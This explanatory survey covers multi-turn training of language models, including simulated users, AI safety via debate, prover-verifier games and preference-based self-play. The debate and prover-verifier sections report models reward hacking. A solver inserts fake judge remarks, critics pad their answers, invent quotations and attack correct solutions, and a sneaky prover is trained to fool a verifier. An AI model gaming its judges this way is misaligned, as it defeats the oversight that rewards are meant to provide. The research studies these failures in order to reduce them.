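S measures how well the final answer matches the known solution. T is the length of the conversation in tokens (words or parts of words), and λ sets how heavily length counts. J is a judge model's score from 0 to 1 for how engaging the conversation was.

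Suppose a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. In reply A, the model writes the program immediately, guessing that the user wants common words removed. In reply B, it first asks whether the user wants this. Let S be 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't, and let λ be 0.0001, so that the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens. The table shows two invented continuations of each reply.

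| Reply and continuation | S | Length | J | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the user misses the mistake | 0 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 0 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2 |
| A, the user has it corrected | 1 | 3,000 | 0.4 | 1 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.1 |
| B, the user answers clearly | 1 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.7 |
| B, the user needs a further question | 1 | 2,000 | 0.7 | 1 − 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.5 |

A's reward is 0.65 and B's is 1.60, so training favours the question. In a similar case, Wu and colleagues found that a judge looking only at the immediate replies preferred the one that guessed, because it looked more complete. Comparing different replies at the same point in a conversation also helps with the problem of having one score for many turns.

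Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on these rewards with PPO and DPO. In the most successful version, the share of programming problems solved rose from 9.3% to 13.0% and the share of mathematics problems from 11.0% to 16.5%. Instructing the model to ask questions, without this training, achieved 11.0% and 12.5%. By far the largest gain was in engagement during document writing, where the judge's score rose from 0.46 to 0.92. The reward had also used a judge model to measure engagement.

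They then asked 201 crowd workers to write a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original Llama, and people finished 10.4% sooner. About 57% of those who used the trained model gave their document a top score, compared with 39% of those who used the original. Some users complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. In a separate test of question answering, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

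### How simulated users differ from people

GPT-4o-mini worked well enough as the simulated user in that experiment, but developers had long assumed, largely without checking, that simulated users were realistic. In 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* noted that direct comparisons with real users were still scarce.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. They used τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles requests to an airline or an online shop, and had the people play the customer in place of the usual language model.

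The simulated customers were too polite and too similar to one another. They tended to give all their details at the start, while people gave them bit by bit. They seldom seemed unsure of anything, and when the assistant made a mistake, they tried something else instead of complaining or pushing back as people did. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

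For each habit, Zhou and colleagues calculated

similarity = 200 · min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is how often the model shows the habit and H is how often people do. If people expressed frustration in 20% of conversations and a simulated user did so in 5%, the similarity would be 200 · 5 / 25 = 40 out of 100. They combined these scores with two others, for whether the assistant succeeded on the same tasks and whether the simulated users' ratings matched people's. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an overall score of 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

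The simulated users also rated the assistant generously. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the assistant seemed by 55% of the rating scale. The benchmark's success label, which checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the correct state, was only weakly related to how people rated the service. The comparison probably understates how much simulated users differ from ordinary customers, because the human participants were acting out written tasks and had no money or flight of their own at stake.

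Medical simulations have similar gaps. Tu and colleagues found in simulated tests that AMIE coped with many patient personalities but diagnosed less accurately when patients had a poor command of English. At the Boston clinic, two patients wanted help with something other than the problem recorded for their appointment. AMIE's simulated patients answered questions honestly from a story that already fitted the diagnosis, so AMIE got little practice with patients like these two.

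### Does practice with simulated users help real ones?

Realism in simulated users matters for training only if it changes how well the assistant serves people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this by training copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users. They used GRPO and kept everything else the same, including the two judge models that scored each conversation.

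A simulated user is usually a chatbot told to play a person with a certain aim. Suh and colleagues also tried versions that opened with real users' first messages or were assigned a personality trait, such as impatience. Their most realistic version was a model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The table shows how often each trained assistant did better than the untrained one. The first column comes from WildBench, where other judge models checked replies to real requests against a list of requirements. The second comes from a study with 283 people.

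| Simulated user in training | Better on WildBench | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot playing a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| With real first messages | 59.9% | not tested |
| With assigned personalities | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Practice with the ordinary role-playing chatbot raised the assistant's training score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 but made no detectable difference to people. When Suh and colleagues paired this assistant with the fine-tuned simulated user, it scored 72.9, while the assistant trained with that user scored 82.5. The second assistant also did at least as well with the role-playing users, which it had not trained with. Its training had covered a wider range of user behaviour, including vague requests and missing information.

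Increasing the model's size from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters brought no significant gain for the role-playing method, but it raised the WildBench result for the fine-tuned user from 68.4% to 75.0%. A more capable chatbot writes more fluently but not more like a user, whereas a larger model trained on users' messages imitates them more closely. The benefit was greatest in creative writing and editing, and absent in mathematics and programming, where success depends less on the exchange with the user.

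These results seem to conflict with those for CollabLLM, which satisfied people after practising with a role-playing chatbot. Several differences between the studies might explain this. Wu and colleagues rewarded each of CollabLLM's replies for its simulated consequences and checked the outcome against a known solution, while Suh and colleagues gave the whole conversation a single judged score. People also rated CollabLLM after a full session, but in the later study they chose between two replies at every turn, which could put an assistant that asks questions at a disadvantage. Practice with an unrealistic simulated user can evidently help, but a better score with that user is poor evidence that the practice has helped.

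The fine-tuned user needed a large supply of human conversations, though, as in the *Overcooked* experiments, nobody had to rate them.

### Building better simulated users

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, clear and agreeable, which prepares them poorly to play an impatient customer. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore started from base versions of Qwen3, which hadn't been trained as assistants. They collected 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including chatbot conversations, online discussions and psychology experiments. Where a dataset didn't describe the speakers, they had a language model describe who was talking and what they wanted. They gave the model only the first 60% of each conversation so that the description couldn't reveal the ending.

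The model first learned to predict what people said in these interactions. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each of 23 tasks, such as playing a character or predicting someone's answer to a survey. Finally, they trained a single 8-billion-parameter model, OSim, to reproduce what the specialists could do.

Training on the collection alone raised the model's average score on the 23 tasks from 26.9 to 41.1 and made its messages shorter and less like an assistant's. The finished model came first or tied for first on 8 tasks, more than any single leading commercial model. On τ-bench, which was not part of its training, its reactions to the assistant's mistakes scored 93.2 for similarity to people's, compared with 93.5 for real users.

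That near-match covers only one of the ways simulated users differ from people, and resemblance on τ-bench may not predict usefulness in training. UserLM, an earlier model that also learned from users' messages in WildChat, had an overall similarity of only 62.0 on τ-bench, well below many ordinary chatbots. Yet Suh and colleagues used much the same method to build the simulated user that produced their best assistant. UserLM may have scored low because it had learned from open-ended chat and was poorly suited to playing an airline customer.

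The judge is also a problem when building a realistic simulated user. Some of OSim's tasks have no correct answer, so a judge model scored them during reinforcement learning, and the specialists began to exploit its preferences. The researchers had to add programs to detect this during training.

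## Debate between two copies of a model

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two copies of a model argue about a question. A judge picks the winner, and the verdict is the reward. One copy wins exactly when the other loses, so the dialogue is a zero-sum game. An equally capable opponent looks for faults in each argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

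### The rules and the reasoning behind them

A debate has five steps:

1. Both copies receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training makes each copy more likely to win.

After training, the model can stop at step 2 and simply answer. The debates are there to teach it which answers it could defend.

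The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly. Irving and colleagues compare debate with Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion program's move is good, but if a second copy replies and the two play on to the end, the novice can count the score.

A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Suppose a user asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, suggests Alaska and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes two weeks. The debaters have made the result depend on how long a passport takes, so the judge doesn't have to compare the two places' beaches, prices and weather.

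Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes shows more exactly how one disputed point can settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes from 0 to 15, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob disagrees. Alice must then give a count for each half of the range, Bob says which count is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half.

| Alice's claim | How she divides it | Half that Bob disputes |
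|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 1 prime from 14 to 15 | none at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The halves have to add up to the previous claim, so Alice can choose which half to lie about, but at least one must be false. In the end the judge only has to check a few sums and notice that 15 is 3 times 5. A range of a million numbers would take about 20 rounds. If Alice had given the right count, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

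Irving and colleagues generalised this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with a program H that has limited time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer only fairly easy questions, the class called P. If someone shows it a solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check (NP), such as whether a sudoku can be completed. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins if she can find a statement x such that

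H(question, x, y) = 1 for every reply y that Bob could make.

Each further turn adds another layer of this kind and lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow with the question, the judge can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

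This result assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power, so Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the side with the correct answer can expect the higher payoff even when its computing time is limited.

The 2018 experiment used pictures because language models were still too weak to argue. The judge was a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels. Without debate, it was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixel to reveal. They couldn't misreport a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. The judge chose the true digit for 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with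 four. An image counted only if the honest player beat all nine possible lies. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. The players chose pixels by searching ahead and learned nothing, so the experiment tested the rules of the game but not whether a model could learn to play it.

### Learning to win arguments about a story

Anthropic (2023) described an early attempt to train a language model by self-play debate, with a judge trained on questions whose answers were known. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), that attempt did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The 2024 paper was the first to report a significant improvement from this kind of training.

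Their debates were about short stories that only the debaters could read in full. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and each debater had to defend the answer it was given. Both made an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech that could respond to it. The judge could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, and a program checked those quotes against the text.

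The debater was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches, 564 of them by people and the rest by GPT-4. In self-play, one of the two copies wrote two versions of each speech, and the debate continued separately from each version, producing four transcripts after two turns. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer across the transcripts containing that speech.

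Arnesen and colleagues then used a version of DPO that takes account of how much better one speech was. If the two versions earned average confidences of c₁ and c₂, training aimed to make the model prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^−7(c₁ − c₂)).

With confidences of 0.70 and 0.50, the target is 0.80. With confidences of 0.52 and 0.50, it is only 0.53, so a speech that did only slightly better barely changes the model. Comparing two versions of the same turn also makes it clearer which turns deserve credit, as with CollabLLM.

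Before self-play, the model won 31% of its debates against versions from other stages of training. Afterwards it won 67%. The judge's accuracy on debates between two copies of the model was also 4 percentage points higher, even though the debaters were not rewarded for helping the judge get the right answer.

For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to persuade the judge without facing an opponent, an arrangement called consultancy. This model also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over the stages of training.

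| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One speaker, defending either answer | 68% |
| A speaker for each answer, scored separately | 72% |
| A speaker for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the advantage came from hearing both sides. Letting the debaters answer each other added at most 2 points, and judges were just as accurate when debates had only opening speeches as when they were longer. Irving and colleagues had expected refutation to account for most of the benefit, but there was little sign that the debaters' rebuttals affected the verdict.

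The opponent seems to have mattered more during training. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before self-play. The consultant appeared to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. The debater's improvement also carried over much better than the consultant's to a different judge, GPT-4o. A speaker with no opponent can succeed by exploiting one judge's habits, but in a debate the judge can compare a speech that lacks evidence with one that has it.

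The task suited debate, though, because the debaters knew more than the judge only by having the story, and a checked quotation is hard to fake. On many difficult questions, the stronger side has better reasoning but no passage to quote.

### Provers and verifiers

A model can also give correct answers that are hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

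They then trained the model to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The large model, the prover, played two roles. In the helpful role it had to write a correct solution that the verifier believed, and in the sneaky role a wrong solution that the verifier believed. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using the known answers and solutions from provers of earlier rounds.
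2. The prover learned both roles by reinforcement learning against the new verifier.

The reward depended on how far the verifier's score for a solution was above or below the average for the same problem and role. The table shows the reward for a score 0.5 above average.

| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.5 above average | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 0.5 above average | −0.5 | 0.5 |
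| Average or below, correct or not | −1 | −1 |

These roles differ from those in a debate. The two provers never reply to each other, and the verifier reads one solution at a time. The sneaky prover must give a wrong answer, whereas a debater in the 2018 proposal may choose any answer. Most importantly, the prover's reward and the verifier's training both depend on known answers, while debate is meant for questions where nobody has the answer.

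Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. People who had played no part in the training could check its solutions about as well as those of the original model. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes. The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this gap by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that the verifier can check it.

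The size of the verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier's original training had used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth as much, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

### Debate training in 2026

The best evidence for debate as a training method comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. In one role it solved a problem, and in the other it criticised the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers kept the judge fixed and used the known answers only to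 measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver began early in training to insert fake remarks from the judge or a critic into its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of them. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when its reward was based on the known answers.

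A gain of 2 points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak. This stability matters more when nobody knows the correct answers, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

The critic learned to win points rather than review solutions honestly. In early trials its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to between 50 and 150 words, and they think that without some such restriction, training would normally end in manipulation of the judge. They also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because it earned points only for a rejection. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge.

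Wells and colleagues (2026) reported similarly mixed results in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy*. With a weak judge, a model trained with a critic solved more mathematics problems than one trained without a critic, though fewer than one rewarded for correct answers. The result comes from a single training run, in which the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the longer version of the game, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and criticize it only in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver still kept improving, perhaps because the judge remained more likely to accept correct solutions than incorrect ones.

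It is less clear whether the critic has to learn alongside the solver, as it does in self-play. Kenton and colleagues report that in early trials, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) suggests otherwise. The researchers had models write many solutions and criticisms and selected those that did best with the judge, without training any of the models. Adding a critic usually made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the strongest criticisms made no significant further difference. However, they used few questions, and selection may have put too little pressure on the solver for a stronger critic to matter.

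In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Some newer methods use the form of a debate but don't have a judge decide the outcome. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), for example, trains a model to weigh competing answers on problems whose answers a program can check.

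### Can rhetoric beat the truth?

A debater earns its reward by convincing the judge, so it may learn tricks instead of better arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how well such tricks work on people. Each of 369 participants read one debate between language models about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a strong first impression. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They could help the side accusing an innocent suspect as well as the side accusing the culprit.

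The effect may be smaller in general, because the researchers kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six language models. Also, only one side used them, whereas in self-play both copies would learn the same tricks and could point out each other's. But this protection fails when the roles are unequal, such as when a critic always has the last word.

Irving and colleagues had worried that people would believe whatever they wanted to hear. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose judges so that about half began with a mistaken view of the topic. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. After reading a debate, people picked the true statement from a pair 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. After hearing from a single advocate, they did so 48.8%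 of the time, down from 51.3%. Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs, but people were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Irving and colleagues had suggested using several judges, and a weighted vote among judges was right 65.3% of the time after a debate, up from 45.8%.

Debate was less reliable at helping model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. This is a problem for training, which relies mostly on model judges.

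### Arguments too long to defend

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always find the false half. In other debates, a dishonest debater may split a claim into many steps, one of them wrong, so that neither side can work out which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to point to the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates the problem of obfuscated arguments with a debate about whether a number is prime. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. If the number isn't prime, Bob can show this quickly with a standard test, but finding the range that contains a factor may be far harder.

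Their solution has Bob give the probability that each step is correct, instead of choosing one step to attack. Alice then chooses which step to examine next, and she gains if she finds one where his estimate is badly off. Suppose her argument has 100 steps and Bob thinks that one of them is wrong but can't tell which. He can give each step a probability of 99%. If Alice can't locate the flaw either, she can't pick a step where his estimate is badly off. This lets Bob express serious doubt about the whole argument without finding the mistake.

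The proof depends on conditions that real models may not meet, such as well-calibrated estimates. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in this game, using questions about long texts. The estimator did not clearly improve, and in a sample debate its estimates stayed near 50%. The prover barely changed, and its smaller claims often had little to do with the original one. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between what the game rewards in principle and what reinforcement learning teaches a model, and they don't think the results refute the theory. They also list as limitations the small models and debates too shallow for the settings where obfuscation arises.

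### From a good debater to a good assistant

Arnesen and colleagues' model learned to defend whichever answer it was given, true or false. This is an odd skill to want in an assistant, since users usually want an answer rather than an argument about it. Their result shows that debate can help a judge, but not that the debater's own answers improved.

The 2026 experiments address this objection by letting the model choose its answer and then measuring whether that answer is right. Wells and colleagues argue that, by this measure, debate could be useful even if the critic behaves badly, because developers could discard the critic and keep the solver. But the same model usually plays both parts, and nobody has established whether a model that learns to make unfounded attacks as the critic also makes them in other roles.

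Irving and colleagues also worried that a model might use some of its capacity to learn to debate and give worse answers as a result. They hoped that looking for counterarguments would instead improve its reasoning. The results in mathematics support that hope, at least when debate is compared with training with a judge alone.

Conversation also requires other skills. A debate starts from a fixed question, whereas a user may need help working out what to ask, or may want comfort more than a correct answer. A critic could argue that an assistant had misled or ignored the user, but these training experiments covered only reading comprehension and mathematics. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones when a question has no objective answer.

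### The verdicts that people still supply

Because people couldn't judge every debate, Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts. This should take less data than training the debaters, since judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Arnesen and colleagues built their judge this way, fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo on 1,611 transcripts with human verdicts. The judge then scored about 20,000 transcripts during self-play, more than ten times as many as it was trained on. However, about a tenth of the human verdicts may have been wrong, and the debaters could learn to exploit any mistake the judge had picked up from them.

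Kenton and colleagues collected no new human verdicts, but their judge was an ordinary chatbot model, so its standards came from the human writing and feedback used to train it. Debate can help a model or human judge assess answers that the judge could not have checked alone. But the debaters can learn only what the judge can recognise once an opponent has pointed it out.

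## Whole conversations judged by people

Two copies of a model can also compete without arguing. Each answers the same question, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) turned ordinary human feedback into this kind of game. Other researchers have extended it to whole conversations, and companies have tried to infer people's judgments from what users do in live chats.

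### A game that the preferred answer wins

The usual recipe gives every answer a score of its own. Munos and colleagues instead trained a preference model that reads two answers together and estimates P(y beats y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer y to y′. One player receives that probability and the other receives 1 minus it. The payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is in effect zero-sum, like Go. Training looks for the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent:

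π\* = the policy π with the largest value of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee more than an even chance of winning. The equilibrium policy guarantees an even chance against any other policy, meaning people will not prefer the other policy's answers more than half the time.

This matters when preferences run in a circle. Suppose three people rank three answers as follows.

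| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each person's preferences are consistent, but persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each of these preferences has a two-thirds majority. Giving each answer a single score can't reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best a scoring model can do is give all three the same score and predict a 50% chance for every pair.

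The game still has a solution. A policy that always answers A loses to one that always answers C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time meets A with a winning chance of

(1/3)·(1/2) + (1/3)·(1/3) + (1/3)·(2/3) = 1/2,

where the three terms are for answering A, B and C. The sum is the same against B and C, so nothing beats the equal mix. It is the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors again.

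Maximising a score also gives erratic results when the groups are nearly equal. If 34% of people rank the answers as person 1 does, and 33% each as persons 2 and 3 do, answer A has the highest average chance of winning. A policy that maximises the score will then always give A, even though 66% of people prefer C. If the extra 1% rank like person 3 instead, the policy switches entirely to C. The equilibrium hardly changes between the two cases. In the first, it gives A and C 34% of the time each and B 32%.

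Munos and colleagues argue that such a mix better reflects a population that disagrees. This is only modestly fair, since each user gets a random answer and has about a one in three chance of getting their favourite. A model given each user's group could do much better. Circular preferences may also be too rare in practice to matter much. On summaries of Reddit posts, the preference model matched human raters' judgments about 78% of the time, and a scoring model of the same size about 76%.

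### What self-play means here

To find the equilibrium, the model practises against a version of itself:

1. The current model answers a question.
2. An opponent answers it too. The opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model, with a number β setting the starting model's share.
3. The preference model estimates the probability p that a person would prefer the first answer.
4. The first answer earns p − 1/2 − τ · log(its probability now / its probability under the starting model), and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

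The last term is the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, and τ sets its strength. With β = 0 this is pure self-play, which can circle around the equilibrium without settling. Munos and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, blending the opponent with the starting model prevents this.

They then trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had a much larger model, Google's PaLM 2, compare the summaries. The table shows how often PaLM 2 chose each model's summaries over those of the starting model and over those of a model trained by the usual method.

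| Opponent in training | Preferred to the starting model | Preferred to the usual recipe |
|---|---|---|
| The current model (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Blend with β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Blend with β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Blend with β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| The starting model (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Training against a fixed opponent again taught the model to beat that opponent and little else. Pure self-play was about as good as the usual method, and mixing a small share of the starting model into the opponent improved it. Munos and colleagues don't claim their method is better, because the two methods used different learned judges and they hadn't fully tuned either method.

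The training still depends on human data, and self-play supplies only the opponent. The preference model, which learned from 92,820 examples of people's comparisons, decides every game by imitating those people's judgments.

The same is true of SPPO, a simpler method that Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. The model writes five answers to each question, and a small preference model called PairRM, which learned from human preferences, compares them with one another. From these comparisons, the program estimates how often each answer beats the model's typical answer. Training then aims for

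log(new probability / old probability) = η · (win rate − 1/2).

An answer that wins half the time keeps the same probability. With η = 1, an answer that wins 80% of the time should become about 35% more likely, and one that wins 20% of the time about 26% less likely. DPO only widens the gap between a good answer and a bad one, which it can do by making the bad one less likely and leaving the good one's probability unchanged.

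After three rounds of training on about 60,000 questions, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model won 28.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, up from 17.1%, after correction for the judge's bias toward long answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from 22.9% to 38.8%. Repeated rounds of DPO raised the Mistral model's score to 24.2%, but it then fell to 22.3%. Another team's DPO version had reached 26.4%. GPT-4 Turbo also judged all these comparisons.

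These were comparisons of single answers. On MT-Bench, which adds a follow-up question, the Mistral model's second-turn score fell from 7.25 to 6.79 out of 10 after one round and ended at 7.34. A model can evidently get much better at winning comparisons of first replies without noticeably improving its second reply.

Newer work still uses a judge trained on human preferences. *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts how strongly the model learns from a pair of answers according to how similar they are in meaning, but an off-the-shelf reward model picks the winner. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) starts from the game of Munos and colleagues, in which the penalty for straying from a reference model guarantees a single equilibrium.

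### Comparing whole conversations

The value of a reply may become clear only later in a conversation, as with CollabLLM's clarifying questions. A car dealer's high opening price looks like a mistake until the buyer agrees to a good price for the dealer. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces MTPO, a method that compares finished conversations. The model holds two separate conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model picks the better one.

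The model still needs to know which turns helped. MTPO trains a value function to estimate, at any point in a conversation, the chance that the finished version will beat another conversation by the same model. The rival conversation always starts from the beginning, so a turn gets no credit for making the best of a bad situation that the model could have avoided. If Q is this estimate for a possible next turn, less a penalty for straying, then the update is

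new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(αη) · (current probability)^(1 − αη) · e^(ηQ),

where α sets the strength of the penalty and η the size of the step. Suppose two possible turns are equally likely and have Q values of 0.7 and 0.4. With η = 1 and the penalty left out, the better turn's share rises from 50% to about 57%. Shani and colleagues proved that repeating this update leads to the equilibrium, though in practice they used a rougher version with neural networks.

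The test task was tutoring. A teacher has to explain a topic, such as the periodic table, to a student who learns best in a particular way, such as through discussion. The teacher doesn't know at the start which way that is. In one bad conversation, the teacher insists on lecturing while the student grows anxious, and finally tells the student that it is their own fault if they don't understand. Only the teacher was trained, and the student was a fixed model, so the self-play was between two lessons by the same teacher, not between the teacher and the student.

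For comparison, Shani and colleagues trained other teachers on judgements of single turns. They also trained one teacher on ordinary scores for whole conversations, to separate the effect of judging whole conversations from that of the game. The table shows how often Google's Gemini Ultra preferred the lessons of the best MTPO version.

| MTPO compared with | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
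|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 91% | 96% |
| Scores for single turns | 72% | at least 93% |
| Scores for whole conversations | 71% | 86% |

Judging whole conversations helped even without the game. The teacher trained on scores for whole conversations beat the one trained on scores for single turns 55% of the time with the smaller model and 82% with the larger.

This fits the role-play research on Sotopia, where scores for single turns helped only when the judge knew how the conversation had ended. Shani and colleagues' main single-turn judge had to estimate how a reply would affect the rest of the lesson. They also tried playing out the lesson from each of two replies before comparing them, but this also did worse than MTPO. They suggest that these estimates become outdated as the teacher changes, whereas MTPO keeps comparing the teacher's latest lessons.

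Despite the paper's title, no people judged the lessons. Gemini Ultra wrote the original dialogues, supplied the preferences for training and judged the final comparison. The result supports the algorithm, but it doesn't show that people can compare two ten-turn conversations reliably or cheaply. In a second task, where a dealer sold cars, the program could check the outcome. A dealer trained only on which of two conversations ended in the better price did as well as one trained on the price itself.

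Later researchers have also adapted simpler methods, including DPO and KTO, to whole conversations, according to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025). KTO needs only answers marked good or bad, rather than pairs, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *UserRL* (2025) compared ways of scoring conversations with simulated users in eight environments. Judging the whole conversation worked better than drawing fine distinctions between its turns, and the trained models also did better with real users in some of the tests. Initial training on examples was essential, as it was for small models playing Werewolf.

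### Conversation length, retries and return visits

Asking people to compare conversations is expensive, but an app with millions of users already records how they react. In 2019, researchers used conversation length and laughter as rewards, with a small collection of chats. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues tried similar signals on Chai, an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

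They tried three kinds of label for a reply:

- whether the user sent at least K more messages after it;
- whether the user pressed the button to have the reply written again;
- how many stars the user gave it, which the app asked about for 5% of replies.

With K = 2, if the bot wrote ten replies in a chat, the first eight are labelled engaging and the last two dull. A small network learned to predict these labels. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels, did not change. It drafted several replies (four in the first experiments), and the app sent the one the network scored highest.

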